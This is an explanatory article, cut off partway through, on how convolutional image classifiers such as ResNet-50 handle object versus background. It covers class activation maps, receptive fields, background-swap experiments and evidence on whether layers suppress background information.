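# How convolutional networks separate objects from background when they classify images

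## What would it mean for a classifier to separate an object from its background?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one name for it from a fixed list, such as "deer", "tench" or "flamingo". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which compute their answer by passing small learned filters over the image. Developers train them on photographs that each have a single label. The label records that a picture contains a deer, but not which pixels belong to the deer. Most of the picture may be forest, and the network processes the forest's pixels in the same way as the deer's. How does the network learn to name the deer and not the trees?

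Foreground here means the pixels of the object that the label names, usually as marked in a hand-drawn mask. All other pixels are background, including those that help predict the label.

Classification is easier than finding the object. Localization also requires a box around the object, and segmentation requires a decision for every pixel. A classifier can name every picture correctly and still be useless for both tasks, because it is trained only to give the right name. The background may even help it. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) reports that its classifier often recognized the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of something greenish. The fingers are background by the definition above, but they are good evidence of a tench because people who photograph one tend to hold it up.

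Image labels alone may not be enough to locate an object. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) gives the example of duck photographs, which show a lot of water but few feet, so a patch of water can predict the label "duck" better than a patch of foot. In that case, even a model with the exact probability of "duck" for every patch would rank water above feet, and any threshold that included the feet would also include the water. The extended version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), divides the probability of the label given the foreground cue by its probability given the background cue. Localization fails when this ratio is below one. One remedy is to add pictures of water without ducks, which makes water a weaker predictor of the label. Whether training encourages a classifier to ignore the background therefore depends partly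 on the training pictures, and how much real networks rely on the background has to be measured.

### From the photograph to a grid of 49 positions

A good example of a convolutional network is the ResNet, introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). Its 50-layer version takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel.

The basic operation is convolution, which applies a small block of weights called a filter. The network lays the filter over one patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant. The patch is narrow but runs through the full depth of the input. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) gives the example of a 5 by 5 filter on a colour image, which covers a 5 by 5 by 3 region, or 75 numbers. The network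 then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation. The grid of one filter's responses at all locations is called a channel.

Between convolutions, the network applies a threshold called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) gives the response after both steps as max(w·x + b, 0), where x is the patch, w the filter's weights and b the constant.

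ResNet-50 starts with 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels that move two pixels at a time, which produces 64 channels of 112 by 112 positions. A pooling step keeps the largest response in each small window and reduces the grid to 56 by 56. Four groups of layers follow, with grids of 56, 28, 14 and 7 positions on a side and 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, respectively. Each group consists of blocks that add their input to their output and then apply ReLU, so the final responses are never negative. All these layers together form the encoder.

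The encoder's output for one photograph is 2,048 channels, each a 7 by 7 grid of numbers. Global average pooling replaces each grid with its mean. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed this step in place of the large, fully connected layers at the end of older networks, and noted that it makes the result more robust to shifts of the object, since the mean does not record where a response occurred. The linear head has one weight, positive or negative, for each pair of channel and class. It computes a class's logit by multiplying each of the 2,048 means by the corresponding weight for that class and adding the products. The softmax function then turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials.

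### How a logit divides by position

The logit can be divided exactly into contributions from each position, even though pooling seems to destroy all information about location. This is possible because taking a mean and taking a weighted sum are both linear and can be done in either order.

Fix one class. Let aₖ(p) be the response of channel k at position p, wₖ the weight of that channel for the class, and N the number of positions (49 in ResNet-50). The logit z is the weighted sum of the channel means:

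z = Σₖ wₖ · (1/N) Σₚ aₖ(p)

Swapping the two sums gives

z = (1/N) Σₚ s(p), where s(p) = Σₖ wₖ aₖ(p).

The logit is thus the mean, over all positions, of the score s(p) that the head's weights assign to each position p. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) named the grid of these scores the class activation map. They used sums instead of the means used here. They also left out the constant that a linear head usually adds to each logit, because it made little or no difference to accuracy. This account omits the constant too, because it doesn't belong to any position.

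Since every position belongs either to the object or to the background, the sum falls into two parts:

z = (1/N) Σ s(p) over object positions + (1/N) Σ s(p) over background positions.

A miniature network with two channels and four positions shows the arithmetic. Channel 1 has weight +2 and channel 2 has weight −0.5.

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Score s(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, object | 6 | 0 | 12 |
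| 2, object | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| 3, background | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 4, background | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Pooling first gives a logit of 2 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 5. Scoring each position first and then averaging gives the same logit, (12 + 7 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 5. The object positions contribute 4.75 of this and the background positions only 0.25, even though channel 2 responds mainly to the background.

In a real network, someone has to decide which of the 49 positions count as object. Each position corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and a square on the outline of a deer contains both fur and forest. The object's and background's shares therefore depend slightly on how such squares are counted.

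The split is exact only for logits. As *CAPE* (2024) points out, softmax is not additive, so a class's probability cannot be divided by position in the same way. A background that adds the same amount to all 1,000 logits leaves every probability unchanged, but one that adds nothing to "deer" and a lot to "fire engine" can change the answer. So a small background share in the correct class's logit does not by itself mean that the background is harmless.

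Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, applied the heads of pretrained classifiers to each grid position separately and recorded the highest-scoring class. The correct class consistently appeared at positions in the foreground, and it could still be recovered there when the network misclassified the whole image. In 2015, Zhou and colleagues had used a map of such scores to locate objects. They enlarged the map to the size of the image, kept the area above 20 percent of the maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. With some hand-tuned rules for choosing boxes, their best network, trained without boxes, missed the object in 37.1 percent of test images when allowed five guesses (42.9 percent without those rules). AlexNet, an older network trained with boxes, missed 34.2 percent, and the stronger GoogLeNet, also trained with boxes, missed 26.7 percent.

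A classifier trained without bounding boxes can still provide a lot of information about where an object is, but it does not outline the object. *Beyond Discriminative Regions* (2023) notes that the final responses are high only on the parts of the object that help distinguish the classes. For a bird, that may be the head, and the wings can score as low as the sky behind them. A low score therefore doesn't show that the network has treated a region as background.

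### Why a position is not a patch of pixels

So far the split concerns positions in the final grid. Reading it as a split of the photograph, in which some pixels contributed 4.75 and others 0.25, requires assuming that each cell of the grid carries information about the pixels directly beneath it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) identifies this assumption, which is doubtful.

The receptive field of a response is the region of the image that can affect it. It grows with every layer. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width as

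r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · Sₗ

where kₗ is the width of the filter in layer l and Sₗ is the product of the step sizes of all earlier layers. In ResNet-50 the first filter covers 7 pixels. The pooling window after it, 3 wide, adds 2 × 2 and brings the field to 11. The next filter of width 3 adds 2 × 4, which makes 19. By the last layer the width is 483 pixels, more than twice that of the photograph. The offsets that Araujo and colleagues list imply that even the field of a corner position reaches across the entire image. All 49 receptive fields overlap almost completely, and a response at a position over the forest may depend on the deer.

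A response in a convolutional network depends only weakly on many of the pixels that can affect it. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured each pixel's influence on a response by sending a signal backwards from the central output position to the image. Pixels near the centre of the receptive field have many paths through the network to the response and those at the edge have few, so influence falls off roughly like a bell curve. In their analysis, the effective field, where pixels have substantial influence, grows with the square root of the number of layers, whereas the theoretical field, which includes every pixel that can affect the response, grows in proportion to that number. In a ResNet for street scenes with a theoretical field of 505 pixels, training widened the effective field from about 100 pixels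 across to nearly 150, which is still less than a third of the theoretical width. An earlier study, *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (2014), found a similar pattern when it looked up image patches with similar features. The matches agreed at the centres of the receptive fields, although the fields extended much further.

In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) chose single cells in the 7 by 7 grid of a 101-layer ResNet and altered the photograph step by step to push each cell's responses towards zero. The pixels that changed most were the ones the cell depended on. For a picture of a bear, some cells depended on the head or an ear, and others on the whole body and the surroundings. Zhang and Günther conclude that activation maps can mislead. Their only example for object classification is this one photograph, which shows that such cells exist but not how common they are.

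A high score at a background position may come from the object next to it, and a high score on the duck may come partly from the lake. Even if the background share were exactly zero, the logit could still depend on the background's pixels. Testing this requires changing those pixels and computing the logit again.

A network's architecture can also reduce the problem. Brendel and Bethge replaced many of the 3 by 3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1 by 1 filters, so that each final response could depend on a patch of only 33 by 33 pixels. Separating the responses by position then nearly separates the object's pixels from the background's, except where patches straddle the outline. The network still placed the correct class among its top five guesses for 87.6 percent of ImageNet pictures, so much classification is possible without the wide receptive fields that ordinary ResNets have.

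### Where the separation could take place

Suppose a classifier's logit for "deer" depends little on the forest in the background. The forest's contribution has then disappeared somewhere between the pixels and the logit, which can happen in only a few places.

The separation may happen inside the encoder. Background suppression is the hypothesis that the encoder's layers weaken or discard background content before it reaches the linear head. If this is right, the final feature maps are close to zero at background positions in nearly every channel. In the miniature network, the responses at positions 3 and 4 would all drop to about 0 and the logit would be 4.75. An inversion, which is an image that a researcher produces from the network's internal responses, should show a deer with little or nothing around it. The object positions have wide receptive fields that include some background, so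 complete suppression would also mean that their responses stay the same when a road replaces the forest.

Pooling could also do some of the separating. Average pooling gives every position the same weight, so it cannot single out the object, but it does dilute responses that occur at only a few positions. A response of 10 at a single position adds about 0.2 to the mean of a 49-position channel, while the same response at twenty positions adds about 4.1. On this account, background responses survive in the final maps, but they are so weak or so scattered that each channel's mean comes almost entirely from the object. Maximum pooling would be more drastic because it keeps only a channel's largest response. This removes the background when that response comes from the object, but it can remove the object when it doesn't. In the miniature network, maximum pooling would return 6 for channel 1,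 from the object, and 4 for channel 2, from the background.

The last place where separation could happen is the linear head, whose weights can be positive or negative. Background cancellation is the hypothesis that strong background responses reach the head, where their positive and negative contributions sum to about zero. Because ReLU leaves no negative responses, the negative contributions must come from negative weights. *CAM Back Again* (2024) reports that a channel with a negative weight lowers the correct class's logit and reduces the activation map's values wherever the channel responds. At position 3 of the miniature network, for example, 2 × 1 and −0.5 × 4 sum to zero. If the hypothesis is right, the final maps of individual channels and their means should contain plenty of background, and only the weighted sum should be free of it. Each class has its own weights, so a forest that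 cancels for "deer" need not cancel for "fire engine". Shu (2026) argues for an account of this kind in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*.

A network could combine all of these. For example, its encoder could remove half of the response to the forest, and its head could cancel most of the rest. Near-zero activations at background positions in the final maps would be evidence of suppression. Strong activations there are harder to interpret, because the receptive fields are so wide that these may be responses to the deer.

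## How much do convolutional classifiers rely on the background?

Convolutional classifiers can usually still recognise an object when its background changes, but they become less accurate. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of photographs from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled training pictures in 1,000 classes, and pasted them onto other backgrounds. The classifier had to name one of nine broad categories, such as "bird" or "vehicle". A ResNet-50 was right 82.3 percent of the time when the new background came from a picture of the same category, and 76.3 percent when it came from a random category.

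### Pictures without the object

Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, measured how well the background alone predicts the label. Many ImageNet pictures come with rectangular boxes that annotators drew around the objects. Zhu and colleagues blacked out everything inside the boxes, dropped training pictures in which less than half of the image remained, and trained AlexNet on the remaining 289,031. On test pictures treated the same way, the network's first guess was correct 14.4 percent of the time, and one of its first five guesses was correct 29.6 percent of the time. Random guessing would give 0.1 and 0.5 percent.

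These numbers measure the information in the background, which is more than an ordinary classifier uses. An AlexNet trained on whole photographs classified 3.8 percent of the blacked-out pictures correctly, compared with 58.2 percent of intact ones. Some of that difference may be due to the black rectangles, which the network had not seen in training.

People make less use of backgrounds than a network trained on backgrounds does. Zhu and colleagues merged the 1,000 classes into 127 and showed volunteers 256 pictures. With the object blacked out, the volunteers were right 18.4 percent of the time and the background network 41.7 percent. With only the object visible, the volunteers were right 81.3 percent of the time and a network trained on objects 75.3 percent.

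In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on 32 networks trained on ordinary photographs. They used a white patch to cover the object in 31,801 ImageNet pictures where it filled 5 to 70 percent of the image. ResNet-18, a small network, still classified 0.89 percent of the pictures correctly. Stronger networks scored higher, and a large ResNeXt, a relative of the ResNet, reached 5.88 percent.

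A more recent test produced higher figures. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) removed objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs with inpainting software, which fills a hole with invented scenery, and checked each result by eye. Six classifiers named the missing object in 13.3 percent of the pictures on average. Only two of the six, a ResNet-50 and an EfficientNet, are convolutional; the others are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information among them. About a quarter of the wrong guesses fell among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one, roughly nine times the chance rate.

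The two tests used different networks and different pictures, and a white patch is much more unusual than invented scenery. The fifteenfold difference between 0.89 and 13.3 percent therefore doesn't measure how much classifiers' dependence on backgrounds changed between 2020 and 2026. In both tests, classifiers sometimes named an object that wasn't in the picture, but usually they couldn't.

### The same object on a new background

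When the object is present, the background matters only if it changes the classifier's answer. To measure this effect, Xiao and colleagues used GrabCut, an algorithm that traces an object's outline, to paste each object onto a background from its own category and onto one from a random category. Both pictures contain marks from cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy comes mainly from the background's category. To make pictures with no object, they covered the box around the object with copies of a strip of the surrounding background.

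The size of the effect depended heavily on training. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and one trained only to distinguish the nine categories. Random guessing would be right 11 percent of the time.

| Training | Background of the same category | Random background | Difference | Background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 | 17.8 |
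| Nine categories | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 | 43.6 |

Across the architectures that Xiao and colleagues tested, the difference was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine categories. They could not find out why it was smaller for the ImageNet networks. Training with 144 classes instead of nine reduced the difference by only 2.3 points, although finer classes might force a network to rely on the object, since a forest does not help to tell two woodland birds apart. Quadrupling the training data hardly changed the difference.

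Changing the training pictures had a much larger effect. When Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on objects with random backgrounds, it classified 71.5 percent of such pictures correctly, compared with 53.6 percent for a network trained on the same number of ordinary photographs. On ordinary photographs, it was less accurate than the other network, at 73.2 percent against 86.0 percent. A convolutional network can therefore learn to ignore the background almost completely, but ordinary training does not encourage this, and the network loses useful evidence by doing it.

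Xiao and colleagues also reported that a classifier depends on the background for about 35 percent of photographs, meaning that it classifies the original photograph correctly but fails when the same object has a random background. This figure probably overstates the role of the background. The accuracy of the network trained on ordinary photographs fell from 86.0 percent on intact pictures to 73.8 percent when objects were pasted onto backgrounds that still matched their category, and to 53.6 percent on random backgrounds. More than a third of the loss therefore occurred while the background still matched the category.

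Xiao and colleagues' best-known figure is for the worst case. For 87.5 percent of the objects, they found at least one background that made the classifier name the background's category instead of the object's. They searched many backgrounds for each object, so the figure doesn't measure how often an unusual background causes a mistake. Some backgrounds do mislead the classifier about many objects, though, and one from an insect photograph made a ResNet-50 classify 52 percent of the non-insect objects as insects.

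### Lost clues and misleading ones

A new background can lower accuracy because it removes helpful evidence or because it adds evidence for something else. Plain backgrounds help to distinguish the two. Sehwag and colleagues replaced the backgrounds in VOC12, another collection of labelled photographs, and accuracy fell from 95 to 75 percent on white and to 46 percent on textures. Both replacements remove the original scene, so the additional 29-point drop on textures must come from something in the textures. On a third collection, Caltech101, accuracy fell from 94 to 85 percent on white and to 74 percent on textures.

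Bersch and colleagues found both effects in ImageNet pictures. When they cut out objects along detailed outlines and placed them on black, white or random-noise backgrounds, the classifiers' accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. They then placed objects on inpainted backgrounds from other classes, ranging from closely related to very distant. They measured the distance between two classes by comparing the weights that the linear heads of ten trained classifiers assign to each class. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points from the most similar backgrounds to the most dissimilar, and it fell for all 35 classifiers in the study. But with some backgrounds, mostly scenes of human surroundings, accuracy rose with distance.

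In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) pasted eight kinds of animals and vehicles onto eight backgrounds, such as sky, grass and buildings. The objects came from COCO, a collection of photographs with a mask for every object. The classifiers had to choose among the eight kinds. Their accuracy for airplanes was 51 points lower on buildings than for the same airplanes on flat grey, but only 4 points lower on clouds. No background made much difference for dogs.

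Buildings appear in 37 percent of COCO's airplane photographs, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the result for airplanes. They are more common in its photographs of buses (69 percent) and cars (61 percent), so a wall may be better evidence for a bus than for an airplane. Li did not test this explanation. If it is right, the errors arise because the background raises the scores of the wrong classes.

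### Do the older findings hold for newer networks?

Xiao and colleagues found that networks that did better on ImageNet were less affected by a change of background, but were also better at classifying backgrounds alone. Their summary, that more accurate models depend on backgrounds less, covers only the first trend. Sehwag and colleagues found the same two trends. The trends are compatible, because a stronger network may extract more information from every part of a picture, including the object. When the object is visible, the evidence from it can outweigh a misleading background, and when it is missing, the network can make better use of the background.

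Li found both trends again in 2026, in a test of 40 ImageNet classifiers that ranged from older convolutional networks to recent transformers and hybrids. Li used half of them to find the most difficult way of assigning the eight backgrounds to the eight objects, then tested the other half on new photographs. Fourteen of the classifiers in the second half passed a check for the effects of pasting objects onto backgrounds. Their average accuracy was 50.3 percent with random assignments and 43.7 percent with the most difficult one. Classifiers that were weaker on ImageNet tended to lose more accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.80. VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, lost 11.5 points, and a modified ResNet-50 with a more recent training recipe lost 7.0. Most of the average loss came from two combinations, airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Without those objects and backgrounds,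 the average loss was about 3 points.

Bersch and colleagues' results confirm that strong networks can also get more information from the background. The BEiT transformers and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, scored highest on pictures without objects. Some of these networks included the missing object in their top five predictions for up to about 40 percent of pictures. Other convolutional networks scored lower.

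Architecture only partly explains how much a network relies on the background, since two networks with the same layers can differ widely depending on their earlier training. In *Segment to Recognize Robustly*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024) took two ResNet-50s that differed only in that earlier training and trained both further on Spawrious, a set of artificial pictures in which each dog breed has a typical background during training and a different one in the test. One network then classified 48.6 percent of the test pictures correctly, and the other 87.3 percent. With the backgrounds removed in both training and testing, the scores were 94.4 and 96.0 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap between the first two is too large to dismiss.

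### Separate models for object and background

If an ordinary classifier separates objects from backgrounds imperfectly, separating them beforehand should help. Zhu and colleagues tried this by giving the object and its surroundings to different networks and taking a weighted sum of their outputs, which worked better than a single network.

Janouskova and colleagues repeated the idea with modern tools. One program finds the object and traces its outline, two ConvNeXt networks classify the object and the background, and a small final step combines their answers. They tested it on Hard ImageNet, which has 15 classes of objects that usually appear in the same kind of surroundings, and on a new set of pictures of the same classes in unusual surroundings. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the outlines came with the dataset.

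| Classifier's input | Typical surroundings | Unusual surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 97.3 | 80.9 |
| Object only | 98.0 | 88.2 |
| Background only | 95.3 | 78.2 |
| Object and background, combined | 98.6 | 90.6 |

Cropping the picture to the object raised accuracy in unusual surroundings by more than seven points. The picture therefore contained the information needed for a correct answer, but the ordinary classifier did not use it. Cropping also enlarges the object, so some of the gain may come from the larger size rather than from removing the background.

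The advantage is smaller when the program has to find the object without help. In that case, the model combining object and background scored 84.3 percent on objects in unusual surroundings, compared with 83.9 percent for the average of two ordinary classifiers with different random starting points. On a difficult collection of fungus photographs, the pair of ordinary classifiers scored 47.8 percent, the combined model 46.7 percent, and a single ordinary classifier 43.5 percent. Much of the benefit in these cases seems to come from using two networks instead of one.

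### Traces left by the editing

All of these tests depend on editing photographs, and the edits can themselves affect the answer.

A mask that follows an object's outline removes the object's colours and textures but leaves a hole of the same shape. This is probably why the background model of Janouskova and colleagues did so well in unusual surroundings, where the background should have helped little. It even classified some pictures correctly that the ordinary model got wrong, presumably because the hole marked where the object was. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, a ResNet-50 was right for 55.8 percent of pictures when a black silhouette covered the object and 34.0 percent when a black box did. The silhouette also leaves more of the background visible, so shape may not account for the whole difference.

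Boxes hide the object's shape but separate it from the background less accurately. They include background in the corners and can miss parts of the object or other examples of it. Sehwag and colleagues found pictures of ants where annotators had boxed only some of them. The size of a box is also a clue to what the object is, since some kinds of object usually fill more of a photograph than others. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects against black, so it could not learn about scenery, and it still classified about 23 percent of the background pictures correctly, twice the rate of guessing.

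*Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026), a study of how networks tell individual jaguars apart, uses inpainting because it removes both the hole and the box. But inpainting software also learns from photographs, so it may fill the hole with something related to the missing object. Xiao and colleagues avoided inpainting because a program might, for example, complete a damaged flower by adding an insect.

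Pasted objects have unnatural edges, lighting and positions. Comparing matching and random backgrounds controls for much of this, and *Inference Dynamics* (2026) makes the control stricter by pairing individual pictures in which the object's pixels, size and position are identical. Li also pasted each object back onto its own surroundings and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers out of 800 changed by more than eight. This removed 6 of the 20 test classifiers on the new photographs, but the average loss was almost the same with them included, at 6.5 points. Moayeri and colleagues (2022) instead left everything in place and added noise to only the object or only the background, though noisy photographs are also unnatural.

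### Why accuracy cannot locate the separation

Even a perfect edit would show only how the output depends on the background. A network that uses suppression and one that uses cancellation could give the same logits for every deer on every background, in which case swapping backgrounds would not distinguish them.

Poor performance on backgrounds alone is just as ambiguous. The ordinary AlexNet may have scored low on pictures with the object blacked out because its encoder discarded most of the background, or because its last layers received information about the background but gave it little weight. Retraining only the last layer or examining the internal responses can help to distinguish these explanations.

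Bersch and colleagues found that in some pictures a vision transformer misclassified, the responses at many patches still pointed to the correct object. The network lost this evidence when it combined the patches into one answer. They examined only transformers in this way and leave open whether convolutional networks fail for the same reason.

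## Do the layers discard the background before classification?

The layers of a trained convolutional network weaken the background but do not remove it. Responses in the later layers are usually stronger on the object than around it, but the final maps still contain information about the background, and some of it affects the logit.

"Suppression" can mean three different things, which papers on the subject often treat as one. Background responses may become weaker from layer to layer, which a researcher can test by measuring the responses at background positions. Information about the background may disappear, so that nobody could tell from the responses whether a deer stood in a forest or on a road. A researcher can test this by trying to identify or reconstruct the background from the responses. Or the background may lose its influence on the classification, which a researcher can test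 by replacing the forest with a road and checking whether the logit for "deer" stays the same.

Each of these can happen without the others. If a channel's response is 0.01 to forest and 0.02 to road, both responses are weak, but they still distinguish the two scenes. Many weak responses can also have a lot of influence together. Forty-five background positions with a score of 0.1 each add up to 4.5, while four object positions with a score of 1 each add up to only 4. Strong responses may have no influence because the head cancels them, as at position 3 of the miniature network. They may also carry no information about the scene, for example if a channel gives the same strong response to everything that isn't an animal.

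The head computes the logit from the final maps, so changing the background can change the logit only if it changes those maps. If the logit does change, the final maps must contain some information about the background.

### Do background responses become weaker?

Some of the early evidence that the background weakens with depth came from reconstructed images. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2014) used deconvolution, which sends all of a layer's responses backwards through the network to the pixels. The method applies flipped filters at each convolution and sets negative values to zero at each ReLU. Where the network had kept only the largest response in a small window, the method puts the value back where that response came from. In reconstructions from VGG-16, content unrelated to the label gradually disappeared with depth, and only the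 most distinctive parts of the object remained at the last layer. AlexNet, which has half as many layers, kept more of the unrelated background.

Yu and colleagues showed only a handful of photographs, and a deconvolution image may not accurately show what a layer contains. In a 2026 study that also inverts a network's responses, Shu reached the opposite conclusion about the background. Even in Yu and colleagues' own examples, the network does not remove everything outside the object. The last reconstruction of a photograph labelled "mousetrap" kept the head of a mouse, which is background by the definition used here, although mice and mousetraps often appear together.

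They also counted how many responses were exactly zero across ImageNet's validation images. The share of zeros generally rose with depth and was higher in VGG-16's late layers than in AlexNet's. They took this as a sign that VGG-16 is better at removing unrelated information. But the count covers the whole image, so it would also rise if each channel responded to fewer parts of the object.

In *Built-in Foreground/Background Prior for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, Saleh, Ali Akbarian and colleagues (2016) averaged the responses of VGG-16 over all channels at each position to see where the responses occur. The first two of VGG-16's five groups of layers responded to edges and the third to typical object shapes. The fourth responded to whole objects, and the fifth mainly to their most distinctive parts. Saleh and colleagues therefore added the averages of the fourth and fifth groups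 and rescaled the sum to lie between 0 and 1 to get a rough map of the foreground. They used these maps to train a segmentation network without hand-drawn masks, and it outperformed earlier methods that also relied only on image labels.

The finished masks look cleaner than the responses behind them because Saleh and colleagues smoothed the noisy raw maps with a conditional random field, a statistical model that tends to give the same label to nearby pixels of similar colour. Some of the sharp outlines therefore come from the colours of the photograph. Averaging can also hide a strong response from a single channel. Each of the two groups has 512 channels, so if one channel gives a response of 10 to the forest and the others give none, the group's average is only about 0.02. Rescaling also removes the absolute strength of the responses. The masks are good evidence that the average response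 is weaker on the background than on the object, but individual channels may still respond strongly to the background.

In a later experiment, *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020) followed the responses through entire networks. They trained ResNets with 6, 10, 18 and 34 layers on about 9,000 pictures of birds, elephants, horses and zebras, then mapped each layer's responses by adding up the absolute responses of all filters at each position. In the networks trained on full photographs, the background faded gradually from layer to layer and almost vanished when the network was deep enough. The maps come from one training run per network, and Seijdel and colleagues describe them without measuring the decline.

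### Background and object category compared

Loke, Seijdel and colleagues (2023), in *Human visual cortex and deep convolutional neural network care deeply about object background*, measured how much of a layer's activity reflects the background and how much the kind of object. They placed birds, cats, frisbees, fire hydrants and suitcases on plain grey or on artificial backgrounds of low, medium or high complexity. For every pair of pictures, they calculated how much the layer's responses differed. They compared these differences with three ideal patterns. In the first, responses to two pictures differ only if one has a background and the other doesn't; in the second, only if the backgrounds differ in complexity; and in the third, only if the pictures show different kinds of object.

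In the early layers of AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, the differences mainly followed the background. They usually matched the presence of a background more closely up to the middle layers and less closely after that, while their match with the kind of object increased. In untrained networks with random weights, the match with the presence of a background lasted until the penultimate layer, so the decline in trained networks comes from training and not simply from stacking layers. AlexNet was a partial exception, since the pictures still clustered by background in its output layer. Loke and colleagues suggest that AlexNet has too few layers to group them by object.

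The results from the early layers are not evidence against suppression, because a network has to process the background before it can weaken it. The decline in the later layers is harder to interpret because the comparison measures the pattern of differences, not their absolute size. If the differences between objects grow from 1 to 20 while those between backgrounds stay at 4, the background's share falls even though nothing has weakened it. The backgrounds were also artificial and gave no clue about the object. As Loke and colleagues point out, a network may not need to separate an object from a natural scene that helps to predict it.

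Loke and colleagues made the same comparison with electrical brain signals from 62 people who were naming the objects. The signals reflected the presence of a background after about 87 milliseconds, its complexity after 91 and the kind of object after 110. The layers that best matched the brain signals also best distinguished pictures with backgrounds from pictures without, with a correlation across layers of 0.99 for AlexNet and 0.62 for ResNet-50. The match may arise largely because the brain and the networks both respond differently to textured and plain pictures, and Loke and colleagues mention image texture as a possible explanation.

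### Are the background positions silent?

Karjauv's 2026 study of pooling shows that the final responses at background positions are not all zero. The study applied the linear head to each position separately and counted a position as background only if it lay entirely outside the boxes around the labelled objects. In a ResNet-50, the correct class won in at least one background position in 34.5 percent of ImageNet's validation pictures, compared with about 55 percent for two other convolutional networks, EfficientNet and ConvNeXt. If the responses at background positions were zero, only the head's constants would be left there, and the same class would win at those positions in every picture.

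The class with the highest score wins even if that score is low, so these responses could still be weak. Karjauv tried to remove them with a threshold that kept a position only if its logits were similar enough to those of correctly classified object positions. In ConvNeXt, this lowered the share of pictures with a correct background position from 55.2 to 45.4 percent, but also lowered the accuracy at object positions from 58.3 to 54.1 percent. Thresholds on the classifier's confidence did not separate the two kinds of position cleanly either.

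### Is the information about the background lost?

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge*, measured how much information about each part of an image a layer discards. Their method adds random noise to the image and makes it as strong as possible while keeping the layer's responses almost the same. If a pixel can take a lot of noise, its exact value hardly matters to the layer. For noise with standard deviation σᵢ at pixel i, the discarded information is the entropy

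Hᵢ = log σᵢ + ½ log(2πe).

Doubling the noise that a pixel can take therefore adds log 2, or about 0.69, to its entropy.

Cheng and colleagues divided each image into a grid of 16 by 16 cells and gave all the pixels in a cell the same noise level. They counted a cell as retained if its entropy was below the background's average by at least a fixed margin, 0.2 for most networks. With a margin of 0.2, a retained cell can take at least 18 percent less noise than a typical background cell. The table shows the average number of retained cells per image at the first fully connected layer, for networks trained directly on each image collection.

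| Network | Pictures | Retained object cells | Retained background cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Birds | 22.5 | 11.3 |
| VGG-16 | Land mammals | 36.1 | 7.7 |
| VGG-16 | Pascal VOC | 26.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Birds | 42.2 | 11.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Land mammals | 43.8 | 5.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Pascal VOC | 39.7 | 9.8 |

The networks retained more of the object than of the background in every case, although the counts also depend on how much of each picture the object fills. Cheng and colleagues had cropped the pictures around the objects, which removed much of the background. For the mammals, the crop was 1.5 times as wide and as high as the box around the animal, so the box covered about 44 percent of the crop, or 114 of its 256 cells. VGG-16 retained about a third of the cells inside the box and about one in twenty of the 142 outside it.

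These counts do not show that the rest of the background is gone. Because the standard is the background's own average, a layer that retained every part of the background equally well would have no background cells counted as retained. Tolerance for noise is also a narrow test. Noise can change the exact colour of every leaf without turning the forest into a road, so a layer may discard the leaves' pixel values and still record that there is a forest. The same limit applies to *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (2022), which applies the measure to a bird photograph and finds that the network discards much of the information in the background pixels. The ResNet-50 results are also limited because Cheng and colleagues replaced the network's single linear layer with two convolutional and three fully connected layers.

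### A network that keeps everything

A network can classify well without discarding any information in its encoder. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) showed this with *i-RevNet*, a classifier whose final feature maps contain everything needed to reconstruct the original photograph.

An i-RevNet divides its responses into two halves, a and b. Each block passes b on unchanged and adds a function of b to a:

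(a, b) → (b, a + F(b)).

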